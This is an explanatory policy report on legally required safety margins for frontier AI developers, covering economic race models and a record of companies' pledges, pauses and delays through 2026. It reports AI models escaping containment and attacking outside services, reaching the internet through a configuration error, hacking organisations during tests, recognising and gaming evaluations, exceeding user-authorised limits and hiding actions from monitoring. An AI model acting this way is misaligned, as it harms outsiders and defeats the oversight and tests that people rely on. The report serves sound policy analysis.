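# Requiring frontier AI developers to keep safety margins that competition would erode

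## What a required safety margin is

A required safety margin is a legal minimum of safety effort, testing time, distance from danger or money that the developer of an advanced AI system must keep beyond what it expects to need. The requirement is meant to counter competitive pressure to cut that margin. Suppose two rival companies each have a new model ready for release, and their planned tests found nothing alarming. Another month of testing might reveal a fault they missed, such as the model helping with a cyberattack when a user splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. But a company that waits alone loses its lead, because its rival signs the customers and uses the revenue to start on the next model. And if the fault is real, much of the damage will fall on people who never dealt with either company. Both may therefore release immediately, even if each would gladly have waited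 had it known the other would too.

A rule that holds both developers back for the month removes the penalty for waiting, but if the extra tests find nothing, customers have gone four weeks without a better product and nobody is safer.

### Terms

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Compute is the computing power they use to train, study and run those models. A chip running safety experiments can't train the next model or serve paying customers at the same time, so arguments about safety effort often turn into arguments about compute.

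Lawmakers need a more precise test of which developers to cover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* gives the same compute threshold for New York and Illinois, and one ten times lower for the European Union. But a fixed threshold will cover more models over time. Only a handful had crossed 10²⁶ by mid-2026, and the analysts Mondaq cites expect about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of them presumably well behind the frontier. That's tolerable when developers only have to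 publish documents, but having to give up a month of time or some of its compute would be a heavier burden on a small developer behind the frontier. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, instead ties coverage to large research spending, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

A safety margin is the extra safety effort, time, money or distance from danger that a developer keeps beyond what it expects to need, in case of error or surprise. A mandate is a legal requirement, as opposed to a company's own promise. Some developers have kept a margin without a mandate. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that multiple companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These safeguards were a margin because they protected against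 a danger the tests had not confirmed. But most risk management of this sort remains voluntary, the report notes, so a company could drop the precaution the next time it falls behind.

Economics has two terms for what goes wrong between the two rivals. The first is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recount that in July 2026 several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment where the company was running them and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face bore part of the cost, though it had no say in how carefully OpenAI contained its models.

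A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, so each waits for others to pay. A published method for catching a model that hides its abilities would be a public good, because a rival could use it without spending anything on the research. The California Legislature came close to this reasoning in *California SB 53* (2025) when it found that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

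### Four things a rule can require

The easiest rule to state requires developers to reserve a fixed share of their inputs for safety. A developer with 100,000 chips might have to keep 5,000 of them on safety research year-round. Such a minimum, in compute or research spending, is a safety floor. It guards against underestimates, because nobody knows in advance how much research it will take to make the next model safe, and a company under pressure will tend to guess low. California State Senator Josh Becker has proposed one. His Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, publish the figures and submit to independent verification, as KALW reported in *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*.

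The obvious way to get around a floor on safety work is to relabel ordinary product or capability work as safety work. Some work is arguably both, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably.

A rule can instead require testing time. A developer that finishes training a model on 1 March might have to leave it with examiners until 1 April, whatever the early results, because some faults take time to surface. The effect of the waiting period depends on which event it must precede. Fist and Khan observe that frontier developers appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. A rule that delays only public release would therefore let the company keep using the model throughout the test. California Governor Gavin Newsom's advisers seem to have had this in mind. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety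 Standards* (2026), their November 2026 recommendations call for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

A more technical requirement sets a margin below a danger level, the capability at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. Suppose examiners use a test of 100 questions on laboratory work with dangerous viruses, and experts judge that a model that answers 60 correctly could guide an amateur through that work. A rule with a margin would require the stronger safeguards from 50 correct answers. Of the four requirements, this one is the most closely tied to the harm people fear, and it depends most on the quality of the test.

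The remaining option is a financial margin. A developer might have to set aside $2 billion, or buy insurance for that sum, before it releases a model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own. The reserve guards against misjudging how much harm the model will do and who will be able to pay for it. It doesn't necessarily make the model safer, but it may do so indirectly if the required sum falls when the developer lowers the risk, since safety work then saves the company money. A reserve is of little use against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

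These requirements fail in different ways. A company can run its 5,000 chips on pointless experiments and still meet the floor, and it can hold a model for a month while overworked examiners barely test it. A capability limit is harder to meet in name only, but it offers no protection against dangers the test doesn't detect.

### How a margin differs from a standard

A standard without a safety margin sets a limit and permits everything within it. Anthropic, a frontier developer, has offered Congress a draft bill of this kind. The bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damages or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, as CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. By the time an official can establish such a risk, there is no room left for error.

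A safety margin sets the pass mark below the danger level because capability tests are inexact. A test of a model with true capability *C* gives a result *M* = *C* + *e*, where *e* is the test's error. Without a margin, the developer may release the model without stronger safeguards if *M* is no higher than the danger level *L*. If the test errs upwards as often as downwards, a model exactly at the danger level will pass half the time. With a margin *m*, the model passes only if *M* is no higher than *L* − *m*.

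Take the virus test again, with a danger level of 60, and suppose that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure, like the others in the example). A model at the danger level then passes as follows:

| Margin | Highest passing score | Chance that a model with true capability 60 passes | Chance that a model with true capability 50 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
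| None | 60 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 points | 55 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 points | 50 | 2% | 50% |

The right-hand column shows the drawback of a margin. With a margin of 10 points, half of the models at a true capability of 50 fail, and their developers must add safeguards or accept delays that those models did not need. Opponents of mandates are right that this burden should count. Only a better test can bring both columns to zero, since no choice of margin does so.

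The arithmetic also assumes that errors fall evenly on both sides, which looks doubtful for current models. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If this lowers results by 10 points on average, it uses up the 10-point margin, and a model at the danger level again passes half the time. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because repetition averages out random error but not a constant bias.

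Models can also improve after the test. Developers now get much of their progress from work that follows a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power on each answer. A score from March may understate what the same underlying model can do in June, so a margin has to cover that gap.

Regulators of banks, aircraft and power grids also build in room for error. Drafters can accidentally count this margin twice. If the experts who chose 60 had already lowered their best estimate by ten points to be careful, subtracting another ten creates a margin of twenty that nobody decided on. To avoid this, drafters should record the best estimate of the danger level and the allowance for error as separate numbers.

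### Three questions that people run together

Three questions need separate evidence: whether frontier developers spend too little on safety, whether a mandate would correct this, and which mandate to choose. In much of the public debate, people go straight from an alarming incident to a favourite rule without answering them.

"Too little" in the opening question means less than people would choose if they counted the effects on everyone. A frightening risk doesn't prove that developers are doing too little, since they might already be spending heavily on it. The presence of rivals doesn't prove it either, though Fist and Khan think competitive pressure to invest in capabilities rather than in monitoring and control could make things worse. Companies have selfish reasons to do some safety work, because they would lose customers if their models deleted customers' files. Any shortfall is more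 likely where the harm falls on outsiders or where safety work benefits rivals.

Even if a shortfall is proven, a law might not fix it. Companies may relabel existing work to comply. Podcast host Rob Wiblin, who supports strong rules, says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that there are not yet enough qualified outside evaluators to audit every developer in depth. Critics also warn that slowing American developers could weaken the country's competitiveness, as The Standard notes in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. If less careful developers elsewhere took the lead as a result, the rule might lower safety overall. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments, because acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

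There are also remedies other than mandates, such as agreements among developers. The legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have asked developers for an independently verified agreement to pace their models until safety research catches up (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

The choice of what to mandate gets the least attention. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by government (ARI, 2026). They also asked for mandatory independent audits, but neither demand specifies how much safety a developer must supply. The right requirement depends on why safety falls short. If a developer has good safety researchers but skips their tests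 to meet a launch date, more compute for research won't help, but a fixed testing period might. If nobody yet knows how to test for the danger, a longer wait will do little because the necessary research is missing.

Fist and Khan separate the steps of the argument in an open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies. The letter called for government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan find three claims in it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They treat the evidence as uncertain and support only measures that would do little harm if the fears proved overblown.

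A supporter of a particular mandate has to win on all three questions, so an opponent can defeat the mandate by winning on any one. An opponent who shows that companies could game a safety floor has defeated the floor, but the shortfall it was meant to fix may still exist.

### The position in December 2026

Neither California nor the federal government has enacted a safety floor for frontier AI. Becker's bill is still a proposal, and KALW's account of it gives no percentage. The California legislature returns only on 7 December, and Wiblin points out that a law it passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes three bills in Congress that would give government power over dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders, the AI Kill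 Switch Act would let Homeland Security order shutdowns, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. The White House relies largely on voluntary commitments. In September it signed an accord with leading technology executives that centres on internal and external auditors, and President Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It has gone further at least once, in June, when Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.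 As of 4 December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

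## Why competing developers may spend too little on safety

### A model of the shortfall

Supporters of Becker's floor and of the bills in Congress assume that developers do too little for safety when left alone. Whether they are right depends largely on how much of the losses from a catastrophe would fall on the developers. A small model makes this relationship precise.

Suppose that one kind of catastrophe is possible and that its probability *P* falls as developers spend more on safety:

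*P* = *p*₀ exp(−*kS*)

*S* is total safety spending in billions of dollars, *p*₀ is the probability if nobody spends anything, and *k* measures how effectively spending reduces the risk. With *k* = 0.5, each extra billion removes about 39% of the remaining risk. The first billion therefore reduces the risk the most, and no amount of spending eliminates it.

If the catastrophe happens, the developer loses *L* and society, including the developer, loses *H*. The developer keeps spending as long as another dollar saves it more than a dollar of expected loss, so it stops when *p*₀*kL* exp(−*kS*) = 1. For society, more spending is worthwhile until *p*₀*kH* exp(−*kS*) = 1. Solving both equations for *S* gives ln(*p*₀*kL*)/*k* for the developer and ln(*p*₀*kH*)/*k* for society. The developer therefore underspends by the difference, ln(*H*/*L*)/*k*.

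As an illustration with invented numbers, let *p*₀ = 0.1, *k* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *H* = 10,000, with both losses in billions of dollars:

| | Where the developer stops | Where society would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $3.2 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Remaining risk of catastrophe | 2% | 0.02% |
| Society's expected loss | $200 billion | $2 billion |

Spending another $9.2 billion on safety would reduce society's expected losses by about $198 billion. The developer would receive only about $2 billion of that benefit, so it is better off keeping the money.

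The shortfall does not depend on the starting risk *p*₀, provided the risk is high enough for developers to spend anything at all. Two people whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold will disagree about how much developers ought to spend, but they should agree on how far developers fall short if they agree on the ratio of *H* to *L*. The shortfall is zero if a developer would bear the whole loss, and $4.6 billion if it would bear a tenth.

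Nobody has a good estimate of *k*, and the answer depends heavily on it. At *k* = 0.1, the developer spends nothing, while society would want it to spend $46 billion. The exponential curve is also an assumption. If researchers have no promising methods for a particular danger, spending another billion dollars on it may achieve almost nothing.

The model also leaves out the benefits of AI, an omission that opponents of mandates have good reason to raise. A developer that ignores part of the harm it might do also captures only part of the benefit, because customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) compare these two effects in *AI Safety and Competition*. In their model of a single developer, a safe product earns a profit of 1 and gives consumers a further benefit *C*, while an unsafe one causes a loss of *L* to the developer and *D* to society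 in total. The developer accepts more risk than society would only if *D*/*L* is greater than 1 + *C*.

If customers gain $3 for each dollar of profit, then the total harm has to exceed four times the developer's own loss before the developer takes too much risk. The ratio of total harm to the developer's loss is 100 in the illustration above, so customers would have to gain $99 per dollar of profit to offset it. But for an everyday fault, such as wrong tax advice, the ratio may well be below four, so a developer that bears only part of the harm might still be too cautious and hold back a product that people would be better off having.

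### Free riding

The spending formula determines only total spending. Suppose five developers would each lose $100 billion in the catastrophe, whoever causes it, and each can use the others' safety research. Once their total spending reaches $3.2 billion, none of them gains by spending more. The five together therefore spend what one would have spent alone, or about $640 million each if they split it evenly. If one spends a little more, the others can cut their combined spending by the same amount and be just as well protected. Economists call this free riding on a public good.

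Free riding can make a badly drafted spending floor ineffective. If a law requires one of the five developers to spend $2 billion on safety, the other four can cut their combined spending to $1.2 billion, leaving the total unchanged at $3.2 billion. The floor raises total spending only if the required amounts add up to more than that.

A binding pact would help the developers. Together they stand to lose $500 billion, so a pact that served only their own interests would raise total safety spending to $6.4 billion and lower the risk to 0.4%. That would close about a third of the gap. The remaining $6 billion would mostly protect people outside the pact, so the developers have no selfish reason to spend it. State legislators who have asked developers for an industry agreement could therefore get one that every signatory keeps but that still leaves safety spending much too low.

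The assumption of a common pool suits published research but not a developer's work to test and guard its own model, which does little to make a rival's model safe. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of a series on modelling AI governance, instead treats each developer as a separate source of disaster. In its example, each of two companies can take a risky action that triples its payoff but brings a one-in-two chance that everybody gets nothing. If both play safe, each gets 1. If only one takes the risk, it can expect 1.5 and the other can expect 0.5. If both take it, each can expect 0.75. Taking the risk gives each company a higher expected payoff whatever the other does, so in this prisoner's dilemma both take it and end up worse off than if they had played safe.

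If each developer's AI model poses a separate risk, the spending model has each of the five developers spend $3.2 billion on its own safety and leave a 2% risk, for a combined risk of nearly 10%. One company's safety spending no longer gives the others a reason to cut theirs, but every company still spends $9.2 billion too little. A government could make up a shortage of shared research by funding it from taxes. It can't as easily take over a company's testing and containment, so the case for a mandate is stronger for that work.

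### When safety also costs speed

Safety work costs money, and in a race it also delays a developer relative to its rivals. Even a developer that would have to pay for all the damage from a disaster may therefore do too little safety work.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

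Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it. Against this, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. Gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). That is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its choice alone. The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least as large as *en*. The formula gives, for example:

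| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of capability (µ) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk. It falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting, which is what a high µ means.

In this model, a disaster harms only the competing teams. They run the risk anyway because each would rather gamble than lose. With two teams at full enmity, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took complete precautions. Making developers pay for all the damage they cause would not solve this problem, but a rule that bound both teams would leave both better off.

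In a model of competing AI teams, Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. This complicates the case for transparency laws, although the model deals only with knowledge of capability and not with knowledge of how careful a rival is.

More competitors can also lower the risk of disaster in one special case, when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the big risks, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the formulas give a disaster risk of about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

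None of these percentages is a forecast. The teams choose their precautions once and can't change them if they become alarmed, and the contest ends with the first success, whereas frontier developers release a series of models and can learn from each.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the threat of a large enough catastrophe would make every developer stop. If the catastrophe would strike everyone no matter who deployed the system, a developer faces the same loss whether it goes first or second. The loss cancels when the developer compares the two options, leaving only the prize for being first. But it cancels completely only if the danger is the same whoever goes first. If a developer believes that its own restraint would lower the total risk, perhaps because its rival is slower or more careful, the size of the catastrophe matters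 to its choice again.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

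The result most relevant to lawmakers is that giving each firm more resources raises the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is above the critical number, but lowers it when the number is below. Restricting compute would therefore reduce safety when there are few firms. Extra resources bring AGI sooner in both cases. A plausible reason for the difference is that when there are few firms, each still expects to gain from AGI and spends part of any new resources on protecting that gain.

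Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so anyone drafting rules can't dismiss the few-firm case. It is an argument against rules that simply make compute scarcer, but a weaker one against a safety floor, which changes the division between speed and safety without changing the total. But nobody knows the critical number of firms for the actual industry, and the model has no way to count firms that are a few months behind.

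The study also conflicts with the spending model on how rivals respond when one company becomes more careful. In the spending model, they spend less on safety. In the Chicago model, they slow down too if the company can convincingly commit itself to a slower and safer course, because they have less to fear from waiting. Both models can be right about different kinds of safety. Rivals can spend less on research when a company publishes its safety results, and they face less pressure to hurry when it tests for longer before release. If so, a state that can bind only some developers would do better to regulate their pace than their research budgets.

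Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that a company may ask for industry-wide rules because they would free it from pressure to keep up with its rivals, even if it has no special concern for the public. This helps explain why heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. It also means that a developer's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule protects outsiders.

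### How early is too early

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms choosing when to release their AI systems. Quality improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and harm to the public falls as quality rises. The first firm to release gets the larger share of the market, so each wants to release just before the other. In Qi's main example, where the first mover takes 70% of the market, the firms release at time 0.38 (in arbitrary units), when quality is 32% of its maximum. The best release time for society is 2.64, when quality has reached 93%. Adding more firms makes release even earlier, though each additional firm has a smaller effect than the one before.

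A firm without rivals would wait until about 2.40. Competition therefore accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the gap between the competitive date of 0.38 and the best date of 2.64, and indifference to public harm accounts for the rest. A pact between the two firms would close nearly all of the gap here, whereas a pact among five developers closed only a third of it in the spending model. The results differ mostly because Qi sets the harm at about the same order of magnitude as the value of the market. If the harm is 100 times larger in the same equations, the best date moves to about 4.3 and indifference to the public accounts for nearly half of the gap.

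The paper is an unreviewed draft that Qi labels "preliminary and incomplete", and its central result has a flaw. In Qi's model, both firms release at 0.38 and each earns about 0.15. But by Qi's payoffs, a firm that let its rival go first and followed at 2.40 with 30% of the market would earn more, about 0.21. It's safer to read 0.38 as the date of the first release only. A larger problem for frontier AI is the assumption that better models do less harm. This fits faults that developers fix over time, such as false answers, but not dangerous knowledge, because a more polished model may be better at helping someone make a weapon.

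Competition can also lead firms to release products too late. When Choi and colleagues add a second developer to their model, each firm can release in the first period or spend that period testing. An early release reveals whether the product is safe, and the rival learns from it too because the two products are built on similar technology. If the firms' own tests are poor, each may wait for the other to release first, so firms release later than would be best for them jointly. This result depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe product with no further damage. Learning by releasing loses most of its value when the harm could be an irreversible catastrophe.

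With accurate tests and a large first-mover advantage, the same model produces a race to the bottom. Suppose testing is perfect, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 55%, and an unsafe release costs a firm as much as a safe one earns. The two firms together would then clearly do better by waiting for the test. But if a firm that releases before its rival would keep 80% of the market, both release early. At 60%, both wait. At 70%, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so either both release early or both wait. Choi and colleagues attribute early release at 70% to fear of missing out.

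The middle case, in which companies race only because they fear being left behind, requires a much weaker remedy than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by breaking its promise, so an agreement needs inspectors and penalties. In the middle case, a believable assurance that the rival will wait is enough, since nobody gains by breaking it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize and underestimate the risks, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If that's right, a developer that races is mistaken about its own interests. Better information might correct the mistake without a mandate, but until then a developer that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma will race.

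### The case that competition raises safety

The race models assume that safety slows a company down and brings it no customers. Anthropic has popularised a more hopeful view, which it calls a "race to the top". On this view, if one developer shows that a careful company can also be a leading one, its rivals will have to be as careful to keep up.

Competition gives developers some reasons to invest in safety. A business that uses a model to write software notices within days if the code keeps failing and can move to another supplier, so the developer and its rivals fix such faults quickly. After an accident, a developer can lose its reputation as well as the customers directly affected. Researchers who care about safety may prefer a careful employer, and those who change jobs bring good methods to their new employers.

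In the spending model, reputation raises *L*, the developer's loss from a catastrophe. If lost trust raised *L* from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the developer's preferred spending would rise from $3.2 billion to $7.8 billion. That would close half of the gap without any law. Reputation can't close much more, because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

How well the market does this depends on who suffers when safety fails and on what a buyer can observe:

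| Kind of safety | Who suffers from a failure | What the buyer sees | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable answers and working code | The buyer | Faults appear in daily use | Strong push towards safety |
| Protection of the buyer's confidential data | The buyer | Little until there is a leak | Weaker push, through reputation |
| Preventing help with weapons or attacks, and keeping models contained | Mostly outsiders | Sometimes only the inconvenience | Little push, or a push the wrong way |

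The shortfall is largest in the bottom row. A pharmaceutical company gains nothing, as a customer, from a filter that stops a stranger from getting help with a virus, and it may lose if the filter also refuses its own scientists' legitimate questions. A rival developer can then win the contract with a looser filter. Customers have even less information about containment. A company choosing a chatbot in early July 2026 could not compare how securely each developer ran its unreleased models, even though OpenAI's were about to escape and attack Hugging Face.

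Defenders of the race to the top can answer that an accident that harms outsiders also harms the developer if it is public enough, because customers and legislators hear about it. That is probably right for accidents that people can trace to one company and that the company survives. The argument is weaker for rare disasters, because a developer can take poor precautions for years without having an accident.

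Safety practices give a company a competitive advantage only while rivals can't easily copy them. If rivals can copy a practice within weeks, it spreads, but the company that paid to develop it gains little and has less reason to develop the next one. Hiring has the same effect, since a researcher who takes a method to a rival spreads it but also reduces her former employer's lead.

The main reply is that safety practices spread slowly and incompletely. Anthropic's supporters point to its safety framework, a document setting out how a developer will manage risks as its models improve, as an example that others followed. Meta published its own 17 months after Anthropic did, which is enough time for a developer to train and release several models. Adoption later picked up, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. But these documents describe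 what companies plan to do, and a rival gives up much less by copying a plan than by delaying a launch.

Incomplete adoption matters because outsiders are exposed to the risks from every developer, including the least careful. In the earlier example of five companies with separate risks of 2% each, if four raise their safety spending to the level society would want, the combined risk falls from nearly 10% to about 2.1%. If the fifth joined them, it would fall to 0.1%. But the fifth company also has the most to gain from holding out, since its rivals have become slower.

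## What developers have done when safety cost them time or money

Most public evidence of how frontier developers act when safety slows them down comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have dropped or weakened safety promises, but they have also stopped work that their rivals were free to continue.

### Promises that companies weakened

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to study how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. The promise didn't cover compute the company bought later, so if OpenAI's total compute grew tenfold, the team would get about 2% of it.

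OpenAI did not keep even this promise, according to a May 2024 report in Fortune. Its unnamed sources said that the team never came close to getting 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI broke up the team that month, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

No accident had prompted OpenAI's pledge, and outsiders couldn't check whether the company kept it. The broken promise alone doesn't prove that OpenAI did too little safety research, since nobody had shown that the team could make good use of 20%. OpenAI's refusals of the team's requests for chips are better evidence, because researchers who ask for chips usually have experiments to run.

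OpenAI also appears to have cut its testing periods. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had about six months before its release in 2023. OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated tests. That is a fair answer for tests a company already knows how to write, but automation helps less with faults that people find by exploring. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months of work.

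In the same month, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Podcast host Rodriguez (2026) sums up the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," which omits these conditions.

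The clause makes some sense for misuse, because a filter on OpenAI's model prevents little harm if a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model. But the same reasoning fails for containment, because the escape of one company's model doesn't make the escape of another's less harmful. The clause is evidence only of what OpenAI might do, but it shows that the company expects a careless rival to affect its own standards, much as the race models predict.

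Anthropic has gone back on more specific commitments. In the first version of its safety policy, from September 2023, it pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. It also promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it reached the third. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level-three protections without having specified the detailed warning signs it had promised for level four, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic skipped a planning step but did apply the stronger protections, which mattered more.

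The February 2026 change went further. The AI blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the new policy drops Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it can't show that the risk is under control. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That exception covers the situation where a pledge is most useful, since a company with a long lead can wait with little risk of being overtaken.

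Anthropic made this change months before the public learned of that year's break-ins by AI models, so it was not a reaction to them. The main argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful one. If that's right, the old pledge might have done little good even if Anthropic had kept it. But then the public can't count on any single developer to stop, which is the main argument for a rule that binds every developer.

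### Delays and pauses

The delay that probably cost the most came before any of these promises. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished training its first Claude chatbot and held it back for more safety testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid setting off a race, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway. TIME judges that the decision to wait likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. A developer will therefore sometimes give up a large commercial opportunity even when no accident has forced it to, although nobody could have known in 2022 quite how large this one was.

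A later delay cost much less. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests while rivals were rushing to release models and he was closing a multibillion-dollar investment round, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

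After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward it for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company was also cautious because of early evidence that Astra, its next model, might be dangerously good at hacking. It acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research but gave no dollar figure.

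OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra less than a week later. By then it had tightened its training environments but had not solved the problem of testing its models. Rodriguez reports that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't establish whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A developer can therefore accept the delay of a real pause and still release a model before resolving an important safety question.

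The second pause began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found software flaws OpenAI hadn't known about. Agents could use these flaws to reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

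Some of the best evidence that OpenAI had been searching too little is that a search of less than two weeks uncovered further ways out, even though the company had already tightened security in August. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. But any determined search of complex software will find something, so a critic would also have to show that an earlier search would have been worth the delay.

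On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within the limits users had authorised. OpenAI gave up a launch planned for October, though the lost revenue is unknown. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers dislike agents that exceed their instructions. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of concern for outsiders than a costly delay over weapons or containment would be.

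On 30 July, Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A testing partner had left internet access on by mistake, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which draws on the company's share prospectus. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Suspending a test protects outsiders from a model that might escape during it, but the developer also learns less about what the model can do, so the suspension is not purely a gain in safety.

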